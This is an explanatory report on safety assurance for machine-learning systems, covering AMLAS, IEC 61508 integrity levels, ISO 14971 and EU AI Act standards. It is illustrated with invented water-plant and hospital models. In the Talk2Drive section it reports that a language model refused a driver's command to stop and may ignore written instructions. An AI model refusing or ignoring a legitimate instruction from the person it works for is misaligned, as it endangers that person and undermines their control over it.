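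Where possible, the best option is a separate protective system simple enough to specify completely. *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods in an Industrial Project* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003) explains that the Canadian nuclear industry requires the systems that protect a plant to be separate from those that operate it. The water plant could do the same. If the model recommends a dangerously low dose for a reason nobody foresaw, the outlet valve still closes when the chlorine falls below 0.3 milligrams per litre, and engineers can list every case in which it should close. The hospital can protect only part of the letter this way, with a small program that checks the draft for stopped medicines. For the rest, the hospital has to rely on the doctor who signs the letter.

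## Turning a safety target into a requirement on a model

Even with a valve that closes when chlorine runs low, the utility and the developer still need to decide how often the chlorine model may recommend a dangerous dose. They can calculate this limit from the amount of harm they have agreed to tolerate and an estimate of how many dangerous recommendations the valve and the operator will stop. The developer then needs a requirement to build and test against. For ordinary software, this would be a specification of what the program does in every case, but a learned component doesn't have one.

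### Partial specifications

Developers often train a model because nobody can write down the rule it should follow. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, give the example of recognising a pedestrian. A rule that looks for an upright figure with a head, two arms and two legs would usually be right, but it would miss someone in a wheelchair and include a mannequin in a shop window. Training examples can't replace the missing rule, because they cover a limited number of cases and the most dangerous cases are often rare.

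ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, assumes engineers have a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of its recommended checks would still apply to machine learning, giving more weight to the checks the standard recommends most strongly. If engineers have a specification but can't interpret the model, 97 per cent of testing methods still apply, but only 26 per cent of verification methods do, such as inspecting a design against its specification. If they can interpret the model but have no specification, about half of each kind apply.

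Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that engineers write the strongest partial specification they can, along with requirements for the training and test data. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each input. A partial specification rules out some outputs and leaves the model to choose among the rest. For the discharge-summary model, it could include rules of these kinds:

- **A condition on the output:** the draft may state an allergy only if the chart records it.
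- **An invariant,** which is a change to the input that should make no difference: listing the medicines on the chart in another order doesn't change which medicines the draft names.
- **An equivariant,** which is a change to the input that should change the output in a known way: moving every date on the chart by a week moves every date in the draft by a week.

If F is the model, g is the change to the input and g′ is the matching change to the output, an equivariant requires that

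F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)) for every input x

The developer can check the rule about dates on thousands of charts without asking a clinician what any of the letters should contain. A program can also check some of these rules while the system is in use and hold back any draft that breaks one.

However, a rule is useful only if the program can reliably recognise what its terms refer to. Defining a pedestrian as something with legs doesn't help a program that can't reliably recognise a leg. Medicines and allergies avoid this problem because they have their own fields on the chart, but "a serious complication" does not. A draft could also satisfy every rule and still give the wrong diagnosis.

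### Promises under stated assumptions

A specification can also take the form of a contract in which the developer promises certain behaviour as long as certain assumptions hold. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes it as

∀i ∈ I. A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A, the output M(i) must satisfy the guarantee G. For the chlorine model, A could be that the sensors work and the contact tank is full. G could be that the recommended dose is no more than 0.1 milligrams per litre below what the water needs.

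Nobody can check every possible input, so Burton replaces "every" with a minimum probability that the guarantee holds, and estimates that probability from a measured failure rate:

λ = (inputs where A holds and G fails) / (inputs where A holds)

Suppose the developer tests the model on 10,000 recorded hours. The assumptions hold in 9,600 of them, and the dose is too low in 12 of those, so λ is 0.125 per cent. If the developer then adds the assumption that there is no storm, this excludes another 300 hours, including 10 of the 12 failures, and λ falls to 2 in 9,300, or about 0.02 per cent. The model hasn't changed, but the utility now has no promise about storms, which is when the process engineer most needs one. She should ask who covers each situation that the assumptions exclude.

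The measured failure rate also depends on the mix of test cases. If the model fails in 0.1 per cent of ordinary hours and 4 per cent of stormy ones, its failure rate is 0.14 per cent on test data where 1 per cent of hours are stormy. At a plant where 5 per cent of hours are stormy, the rate is 0.30 per cent. Burton warns that for complex systems, nobody knows the real mix exactly, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

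Some assumptions fail without anyone noticing. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* points out that electronic records don't capture the fluid patients lose through their skin and breath. A system that relies on the record may recommend more fluid even when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

### From a hazard to an assurance case

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for deriving such requirements and collecting the evidence that a model meets them. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Applied to the chlorine model, they would run as follows:

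1. The team takes the hazards of the whole plant and decides which safety requirements fall on the model. It can ask less of the model if a separate device without machine learning also protects the public. The process engineer is essential here, because AMLAS takes the plant's hazards and acceptable risk as given and doesn't check them.
2. The developer and the process engineer turn "recommend enough chlorine" into something measurable. There must be requirements for performance, such as a maximum error, and for robustness, such as keeping to that maximum in very cold water or when a sensor fails. Domain experts then review the requirements, or the team simulates a model that obeys them. If a simulated model that is always 0.1 milligrams too low lets microbes survive, the limit is wrong.
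3. The team specifies what data it needs, then collects separate sets for training, for the developer's own tests and for final verification. Experts label the data and judge whether it represents the plant.
4. The developer trains several models, chooses one and records the reasons. The choice often involves a trade-off between kinds of error, which the process engineer should help to make.
5. Other people test the model on data that the developer has never seen, and look for realistic conditions that make it fail. Experts suggest the difficult combinations, such as a storm during cleaning.
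6. The utility installs the model, tests it with the rest of the plant and sets up monitoring of the assumptions. Operators can try it while they keep the power to overrule it.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

Misunderstandings are most likely at the second stage, because a measurable requirement may look nothing like the original concern. In Hawkins and colleagues' pedestrian example, the requirement to identify people near a crossing in their correct position becomes a limit on the size of the boxes drawn around them in an image. No box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person. A road-safety expert could reasonably approve the original requirement without knowing whether the 10 per cent limit is safe.

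The data stage needs experts too, since data can be plentiful and still have gaps. A system that recognises 43 road signs in seven kinds of weather, at seven times of day and with eight levels of obstruction has to handle 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues also cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6 per cent). How experts settle disagreements also matters. In a study of eye images, a model's errors fell by 30 per cent when its labels came from three specialists who discussed their differences instead of taking a majority vote.

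AMLAS produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says safety cases were formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims until each can be supported directly by evidence, such as a test result. It also lists the assumptions and marks claims that still lack support. Assurance cases can run to several hundred pages, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that people still review them mostly by hand. A process engineer may so need a short version with the claims she is qualified to judge.

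Teams have since applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert, an emergency braking system and other products. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a new hazard found after a system for diagnosing prostate cancer went into clinical use. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to reconsider its hazard analysis, which is partly why the 2025 version puts more weight on monitoring. These cases show that engineers can carry out the method, but not whether it makes products safer, because nobody has compared similar projects with and without it. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge they still don't know how to define precise measures for the model's safety requirements.

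### Four unsafe decisions in sepsis treatment

The most detailed medical example concerns the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis in intensive care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the system learned from the records of 17,083 patients. The system divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 patient states and recommends doses based on that state.

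Doctors have no complete rule for the right dose. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that even the traditional target for blood pressure doesn't suit every patient with sepsis. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, therefore asked expert clinicians to help define decisions that were almost certainly wrong. They settled on four, covering too much and too little of each treatment:

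| Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which clinicians made this decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is low | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is high | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid when blood pressure and the pressure in the central veins are both low | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum fluid dose when blood pressure is normal and the patient has already accumulated a lot of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

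The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the decisions that earn the highest total reward. Originally, the reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Festor and colleagues retrained the system with an added 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

Clinicians made unsafe decisions in 21,489 of 984,269 blocks. The original system recommended unsafe decisions in 20,079 blocks and the retrained one in 18,929, which is 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians. The system's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, compared with about 0 for the clinicians' decisions. The drop doesn't necessarily mean worse treatment, because the new score includes the penalties.

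The retrained system still recommended almost 90% as many unsafe decisions as the clinicians made. A penalty makes a decision less attractive but doesn't forbid it. Another reason may be that the system gives every patient in the same state the same dose, even if only some of them have low blood pressure. All four definitions use numbers in the patient's record, so an ordinary program could catch all 18,929 unsafe recommendations.

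But blocking all of these recommendations might be a mistake. Doctors deliberately raise a patient's blood pressure after some kinds of brain haemorrhage. Festor and colleagues also think that clinicians may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and that the data probably included some people at the end of life. A better rule would be to send each recommendation to a doctor and explain which definition it meets.

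The study used old records and treated no patients, so it can't show whether the change would save lives. It also left out known hazards, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure. Still, the clinicians' contribution was specific enough to test, unlike a general instruction to "avoid harmful doses". AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) has since extended it to systems like this one.

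### Models that somebody else trained

A hospital that buys a language model can't carry out all of AMLAS, because another company has already chosen the data and trained the model. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional machine learning, not large language models. The hospital can still identify hazards, write requirements, test the drafts and monitor their use, but it has to rely on what the company discloses about the data and training.

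In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tried to build a safety argument under these conditions. They studied Talk2Drive, open-source software that transcribes a driver's spoken command, passes it to a language model and turns the reply into instructions for the car. They tested four models, each on 30 commands for motorways, junctions and parking.

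One model refused a command to stop. Some replies arrived in under 0.1 seconds, but some models that do well at other tasks took many seconds, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres every second. Feakins and colleagues marked several claims in their argument as incomplete, including how anyone would monitor the model's safety on the road. They intended the test to show that such failures occur, not to measure how often. Thirty commands would be too few to measure that, because a model that passed all 30 could still fail about 1 command in 10.

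Car makers can add written instructions on how the model should behave, but these only work if the model follows them, and it may not. Papers such as *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) propose new argument patterns for driving models that take instructions in ordinary language.

### How often the chlorine model can be wrong

At the invented water plant, suppose the model now recommends a dose every five minutes instead of every hour, or 105,120 times a year. If 99.9 per cent of the recommendations are correct, about 105 are wrong. Most of these are slightly high or slightly low, but 1 in 100 of them is hazardous, meaning under-treated water would reach the town if nothing stopped it. The outlet valve is the trip, which shuts the process down automatically, and it fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed.

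105,120 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0105 harmful events a year

That is about one event in 95 years. The utility's target is 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years, so the plant's rate is about 105 times too high.

The developer could try to close this gap by improving the model alone. With the valve unchanged, hazardous recommendations would have to fall from about one a year to one in 100 years. Proving such a low rate would be much harder than promising it. If hazardous recommendations occur at random at a rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). To be 95 per cent confident that r is below 0.01, the utility needs this chance to be 5 per cent or less:

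e^(−0.01T) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20) / 0.01 ≈ 300 years

The plant would therefore have to run for 300 years without a hazardous recommendation. Without a valve, it would take 30,000 years. The utility could collect the evidence faster by watching 300 plants for a year, but only if their water and equipment were similar enough. It could also simulate storms, but the simulations would include only the conditions that someone had thought of.

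Suppose the utility adds a second, independent trip, which stops the pumps if a separate instrument on the main to the town detects too little chlorine. If the pump trip also fails once in 100 demands, the expected number of harmful events falls to 0.000105 a year. This is just above the target, so the pump trip must fail no more than once in about 106 demands. The model then needs to make no more than about one hazardous recommendation a year, which the developer could demonstrate with three years without one, instead of 300.

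The trips are much easier to test than the model. Staff can feed an instrument water with too little chlorine and check that the valve closes. About 300 successful tests in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that the valve fails less than once in 100 demands, if the test conditions match real ones.

### Integrity levels

Engineers call the chance that a protective function doesn't work when needed its probability of failure on demand, or PFD. For hardware that can fail without anyone noticing until the next test, a common approximation is

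PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the yearly rate of such hidden failures and T is the number of years between tests. If the valve sticks once in 50 years on average and staff test it annually, its PFD is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1 in 100. Testing it every three months would reduce the PFD to 1 in 400, if each test finds every fault.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety (safety that depends on equipment responding correctly), groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

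| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | From 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | From 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | From 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | From 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 |

The outlet valve is at the more reliable end of SIL 1, and the pump trip has to be just inside SIL 2. If the utility wanted to meet its target with a single trip, that trip would have to fail less than once in about 10,500 demands, which is SIL 4. The table applies to functions that act no more than once a year. The standard classifies functions that act more often by their dangerous failures per hour, and the outlet valve, with 1.05 demands a year, is just over that limit.

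An integrity level also determines how carefully engineers must develop the software. Cars have a similar scale, from ASIL A to ASIL D. Software doesn't wear out like a valve, so the standards rely largely on prescribed design and checking methods to prevent mistakes. Many of these methods assume a specification or code that people can inspect, so a developer can't give a neural network an integrity level just by reporting a low error rate.

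IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, also limits how much credit the utility can claim for the model. Engineers cannot assume that an ordinary control system not built to that standard has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.088 times a year. With the outlet valve alone, that rate gives 0.00088 harmful events a year, almost nine times the target, even if the model has a perfect record.

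### What the layers have in common

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each trip is no more likely to fail when the model makes a hazardous recommendation than at any other time. The main claims in the water plant's assurance case might be:

- The model makes a hazardous recommendation no more than about once a year. The evidence is its test results.
- The outlet valve and the pump trip each fail about once in 100 demands or less. The evidence is the staff's tests.
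- Nothing that causes a hazardous recommendation also disables the trips. So far there is no evidence for this.

Suppose that, to save money, the utility connects the model and both trips to one chlorine sensor. If the sensor reads too high, the model recommends too little chlorine and neither trip sees anything wrong. If this causes just 1 in 20 hazardous recommendations, the calculation becomes

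1.05 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.053 harmful events a year

This is about 500 times the figure for independent trips. Making both trips ten times more reliable would barely change it, but giving each its own sensor would remove this particular cause.

Safeguards with separate sensors may still fail together if they rely on the same assumption. When the utility drains half the contact tank, water passes through so quickly that microbes can survive even if the chlorine level at the outlet is above the valve's limit. The valve would stay open, as its specification requires, and a pump trip with the same limit would not stop the pump. The safeguards might also fail together if the same technician miscalibrates every sensor.

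Salay and Czarnecki suggest training different types of model and letting them vote, but this is a weaker safeguard if the models learned from the same data, because they may have the same gaps. Conventional software can have this problem too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

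Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which a car decides whether a pedestrian is present by taking the majority result from a series of images. If each result is right 80 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority result from five images is right 94 per cent of the time. But if glare hides the pedestrian in one image, it probably hides her in the next too, so the errors are unlikely to be independent.

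The errors in the water plant may also come in clusters. At one recommendation every five minutes, 105 wrong recommendations could all come from one night with a dirty sensor. If hazardous recommendations come in runs of ten and the valve has to act only once per run, it has to act about once every ten years instead of once a year. With the outlet valve alone, this reduces the expected harm to about 0.001 events a year, still ten times the target. The parties should therefore count separate events as well as wrong recommendations.

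When a shared cause could defeat a whole safety system, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation doesn't normally accept a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 demands, even if the multiplication gives a smaller number.

### Guidance on AI in safety functions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives developers of learned components little guidance. It recommends against using AI to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, is more useful because it covers both where a system uses AI and how well engineers can check that AI.

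The report distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that is outside the function but affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. The chlorine model belongs to the second group as long as the valve has its own sensor and logic. If the utility let a model decide when to close the valve, that model would become part of the safety function and need much stronger evidence.

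TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would provide the necessary assurance. For Class III, they can't yet identify such methods. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might be Class I, while a large language model that controlled the valve would probably be Class III. The report contains only guidance, and ISO and IEC started a follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn it into requirements.

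The nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles for AI in September 2024. The regulators advise developers to match their precautions to the consequences of a failure and the AI's degree of autonomy, and to use established nuclear safety practice where it applies. The principles do not set a failure probability that a developer may claim for an AI component. An operator who wanted a model to shut down a reactor would have to justify the claimed probability to the regulator, but might not need one for a model that only advises on maintenance.

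## How standards fix some terms and leave others open

A hospital and a developer seldom have to define every term themselves, because published standards already define words such as "hazard" and "risk". The committees that write these standards specify some matters exactly and deliberately leave others to whoever applies the standard, including how much risk is acceptable for medical devices and for AI under European law.

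### Committees, consensus and ballots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain. Each national body that wants to take part in a committee nominates experts, who may work for manufacturers, consultancies, universities, test laboratories or regulators. The experts draft the text in a working group, and each national body then has one vote on it.

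ISO aims for consensus, which it defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". This doesn't require unanimity, so a single country can be overruled, but if every manufacturer objects, the committee has to keep talking. Someone has to judge whether an objector is an "important part", and a lone patient representative may not seem like one.

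In the main ballot, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and votes against that give no technical reason don't count. Suppose 30 participating countries vote, 22 for and 8 against. The draft fails despite 73 per cent support, because 27 per cent of the votes are against. If one of the eight abstains instead, 7 of 29 votes (24 per cent) are against and the draft passes. A committee can therefore get a draft passed by softening a sentence until one opponent no longer votes against it, which is probably one way that vague wording gets into standards.

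Only some of the text in a standard is binding on a company that claims to follow it. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can ignore every "should" and still comply. Annexes can be normative (binding) or informative. Some documents contain no requirements. For example, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned report that will only explain how other standards fit together. Following a standard is usually voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it.

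### What ISO 14971 fixes

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. It fixes the terms, the process and the records. Suppose that the discharge-summary model counts as a medical device. The developer would have to:

1. State the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and identify the hazards.
2. Estimate the probability and severity of harm for each hazardous situation.
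3. Compare each risk with criteria that the developer set in advance.
4. Reduce unacceptable risks, first by safer design, then by protective measures, and only then by warnings or training.
5. Judge whether all the remaining risks together are acceptable.
6. Keep collecting information after release and reopen the analysis if necessary.

The results go into a risk management file, where an auditor can trace each hazard from its discovery to the evidence that the developer controlled it. The order in the fourth step matters to the hospital because it means a developer can't simply tell doctors to "check carefully for stopped medicines" if a program could reliably find them.

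The standard leaves the criteria for the third step, including the number itself, to the developer. The developer's top management must set a policy for choosing them that takes account of regulations, relevant standards, the accepted state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders.

Suppose two companies, North and South, sell models that each cause one serious injury per 40,000 letters. North accepts up to one serious injury per 10,000 letters, so ISO 14971 requires nothing more from it on this hazard. South's limit is one per 100,000, so it has to add another check or, if that isn't practicable, show that the benefits outweigh the risk. Both can comply with the standard. At a hospital that sends 20,000 letters a year, North's limit would allow two serious injuries a year, while South's would allow one every five years.

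A company can also make a risk look smaller by dividing it up. Suppose a third developer accepts any hazard that injures fewer than 1 patient in 50,000, and lists ten kinds of omission that each injure 1 in 80,000. All ten pass, although together they injure 1 in 8,000. The fifth step is partly meant to catch this, but the developer also chooses the criterion for that step.

### For and against the open criterion

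ISO 14971 applies to devices ranging from wooden tongue depressors to pacemakers, so no single limit on acceptable risk could suit them all. Patients accept much more risk from a device that keeps them alive than from one that only saves their doctor time. The people who know a treatment best can set a suitable limit and tighten it as technology improves, without waiting years for a committee to revise the standard. When a field has enough evidence about one kind of product, a separate standard can add numerical requirements, as ISO 15197 does for glucose meters.

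The argument against this is that customers can't tell North from South. Both companies can truthfully say they follow ISO 14971, and a hospital that asks only for a certificate won't learn that North accepts ten times as much risk as South. North also has a commercial reason to keep its looser limit, because extra checks cost money.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation narrows this gap by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, even if a risk already meets their own criterion. North would therefore have to explain why it hadn't added South's check. That argument works best for mature products, where people can point to what competitors do, and there is little settled practice for letters that a language model drafts. The openness of ISO 14971 seems right for an international standard, but a hospital shouldn't carry it over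 into its contract. The hospital can ask bidders for their acceptability criteria and then write its own limit into the specification.

### What BS/AAMI 34971 adds

ISO 14971 doesn't mention most of the ways in which machine learning goes wrong. In 2023, BSI and the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to applying the standard to machine learning. It keeps the same process and adds examples of hazards, which fall into five broad groups:

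- **Data management:** the developer trains the model on discharge letters that already omit stopped medicines.
- **Bias:** most of the letters come from surgical wards, so the model does worse on elderly patients with several illnesses.
- **Storage, security and privacy:** a draft includes details from another patient's chart.
- **Overtrust:** doctors begin to skim after months of good drafts.
- **Adaptive systems:** the model continues to learn after release and drifts away from the version that the developer tested.

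The examples here describe the invented model and do not come from the guide. A developer who works through the list is more likely to ask about doctors who skim, a problem that testing the drafts alone would never reveal. But the guide makes recommendations and sets no limits, so North and South could both follow it and accept very different risks. In May 2024, standards bodies approved work on a further guide to machine learning. CEN-CENELEC's *prCEN ISO/TS 24971-2* states that it, too, will leave the ISO 14971 process unchanged.

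### Two meanings of "risk"

Committees can also define the same word differently. ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management for any organisation, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for committees writing about safety, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 14971 and the EU's AI Act use the second definition.

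An organisation can reduce the first kind of risk without making anyone safer. Suppose a developer's model drafts 80,000 letters a year, 1 in 8,000 of them leads to an injury, and each injury costs the developer £50,000 in compensation. The developer expects to pay £500,000 a year, but a bad year could cost twice that and ruin its budget, so it buys insurance for a fixed £600,000. This removes almost all the uncertainty about its budget, and ISO 31000 lists insurance among the ways to treat a risk. The risk in the Guide 51 sense is unchanged, because ten patients a year still get hurt.

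If the developer tells a clinician at this point that it has "reduced the risk", the statement is true in one sense, but she will probably take it in the other.

Under ISO 31000, an organisation chooses its own objectives, and if patient safety is one of them, the insurance does nothing for that objective. Suppose the doctors' own letters injure 2 patients in 8,000 and the model's injure 1. A hospital that delays the model for a year gives up that improvement. ISO 31000's wider definition includes this loss as an effect on the hospital's objective, whereas a Guide 51 analysis of the model covers only the harm the model might do. For a specification, though, Guide 51's narrower definition is safer because it doesn't depend on whose objectives the parties have in mind.

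### The definition behind the EU's standards

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and relies on European standards for the detail. In 2021, two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up JTC 21, a joint committee on AI. If the European Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the company meets the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise.

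Existing international standards on AI were not a good fit for the AI Act, though adopting them would have been the simplest course. ISO and IEC had published guidance on AI risk (ISO/IEC 23894) and a standard for managing AI in an organisation (ISO/IEC 42001). The Act takes its definition of risk from product-safety law, and the European Commission's slides *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) contrast this with "effect of uncertainty" definitions. The slides also criticise the international standards for focusing on organisations more than products, offering more guidance than requirements and leaving gaps.

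The definition of risk was an important objection, but one of several. In February 2026, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management because of "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'" and in the overall objective. A company's system could protect its own objectives very well and still fail to protect the people the Act covers.

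JTC 21 drafted its own risk standard, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which follows the product-safety approach. It uses the Guide 51 definition of risk, states that it is not for managing the risks that organisations face, and mentions ISO 31000 only in an informative annex. But CEN had already adopted the international guidance, which builds on ISO 31000, as *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). Once the new standard is published, developers will have two European standards on AI risk that define risk differently.

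Like ISO 14971, the draft also requires the company that provides an AI system to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but sets no levels itself. All six of its annexes are informative (non-binding), including one that discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, such as privacy. The Act doesn't set levels either. It requires testing against thresholds that the company has defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose.

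The draft's definition of acceptable risk depends on a value judgement. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, which reproduces part of the draft, an acceptable risk is one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". In practice, the company has to decide what those values are. The draft also treats "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as synonyms, while HSE's framework distinguishes them, so a British process engineer could easily misread the draft.

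The Commission may still object to this openness. It has told the Ombudsman that it will check finished standards against a list of criteria, one of which is that the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices. CEN could answer that a limit isn't arbitrary if a company has to justify it through a set process. But North and South would both have followed such a process and arrived at limits that differ by a factor of ten.

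### Late standards and later duties

The committee has repeatedly missed its deadlines. The table draws on notices from the standards bodies and on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
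| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, with the aim of finishing by the end of 2026 |
| May 2026 | The draft risk standard goes out for comment and a vote |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears, on quality management |
| 30 March 2027 | CEN's planned publication date for the risk standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the high-risk uses that the Act lists |
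| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

The EU postponed the last two dates partly because the standards weren't ready. The first harmonised standard is EN 18286:2026. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. At that time, the other standards were still in development.

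If the chlorine model were for sale in the EU, the December 2027 date might apply, because the Act's list includes safety components in the supply of water. The developer and the utility would first have to agree whether a model that only recommends doses is a safety component. A discharge-summary model that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the 2028 date. Even if CEN publishes the risk standard on schedule, the chlorine model's developer would then have about eight months before its duties start, and the Commission would need part of that time to review the standard.

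Under the emergency measures described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the measures also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. A smaller group can write faster, but it is less likely to include someone who would notice that a requirement makes no sense in a hospital.

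### Guidance for power, water and transport

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's harmonised standards. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and in April 2026 it announced a version for critical infrastructure such as energy, water and transport. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a "profile" that would help operators choose ways to manage risk and then state their requirements in a form that developers can act on. The profile would also reconcile the definitions that AI and infrastructure specialists use.

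This is very close to what the water utility needs. The concept note says, for example, that infrastructure needs AI that degrades gracefully. At the plant, this could mean that if the cloudiness sensor fails, the model stops recommending doses and shows the operator the reason and the standard dosing table. Operators at another plant might want the model to keep recommending doses with a wider safety margin. A developer can't build "graceful degradation" until the operator has chosen one of these, and a good profile would prompt the operator to choose.

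NIST has invited operators, developers and others to help write the profile, and ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) asks the standards community to identify existing standards that the profile should match. NIST's main AI programme page showed no sign of a draft when it was updated on 30 September 2026. NIST is also revising the framework itself, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework's current definition of risk borrows from ISO 31000 and includes good as well as bad consequences, so an American developer and a European utility could start with the same misunderstanding as the developer and the clinician.

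The vocabulary also changed for political reasons. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence". NIST's programme page now abbreviates it to "SI", which most water plant engineers already use for metric units.

In December 2025, cyber-security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves. The agencies advise operators to understand how AI can fail, consider whether a particular use justifies the added risk, set up governance and testing, and keep people in charge with a safe fallback if the AI fails. They also tell operators to ask suppliers where a product contains AI, and they strongly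 advise against leaving safety decisions to language models.

At the water plant, this supports keeping the outlet valve separate from the chlorine model. It doesn't help the utility decide how often the model may be wrong, because the principles set no failure rates.

### Who takes part, and who doesn't

Critics of the European process argue that a technical committee is the wrong place to settle questions of value:

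1. Deciding how much risk to a patient is acceptable, and who may decide it, is a question of value.
2. A harmonised standard influences that decision and has legal effects.
3. The people who bear the risk have little say in the committee.

The committee therefore makes decisions about people who can't influence those decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The group wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

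The evidence on the third premise is poor. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) puts attendance at JTC 21's November 2025 meeting at around 200. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

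How the "independent" members are classified could change the result of a headcount. Suppose a committee of 100 has 45 people from industry, 45 from public bodies, universities and civil society, and 10 who call themselves independent. If those ten are consultants who work mostly for industry, industry has a majority, with 55 members. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to write the drafts. The Commission acknowledges that consumer, union, environmental and small-business groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process, although EU grants offset most of their costs.

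These groups do have some influence. The small-business group leads the working group that wrote the risk standard, the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumers' organisation has experts in every working group. The Commission's reply doesn't list a patients' organisation among the active participants, but its list isn't complete.

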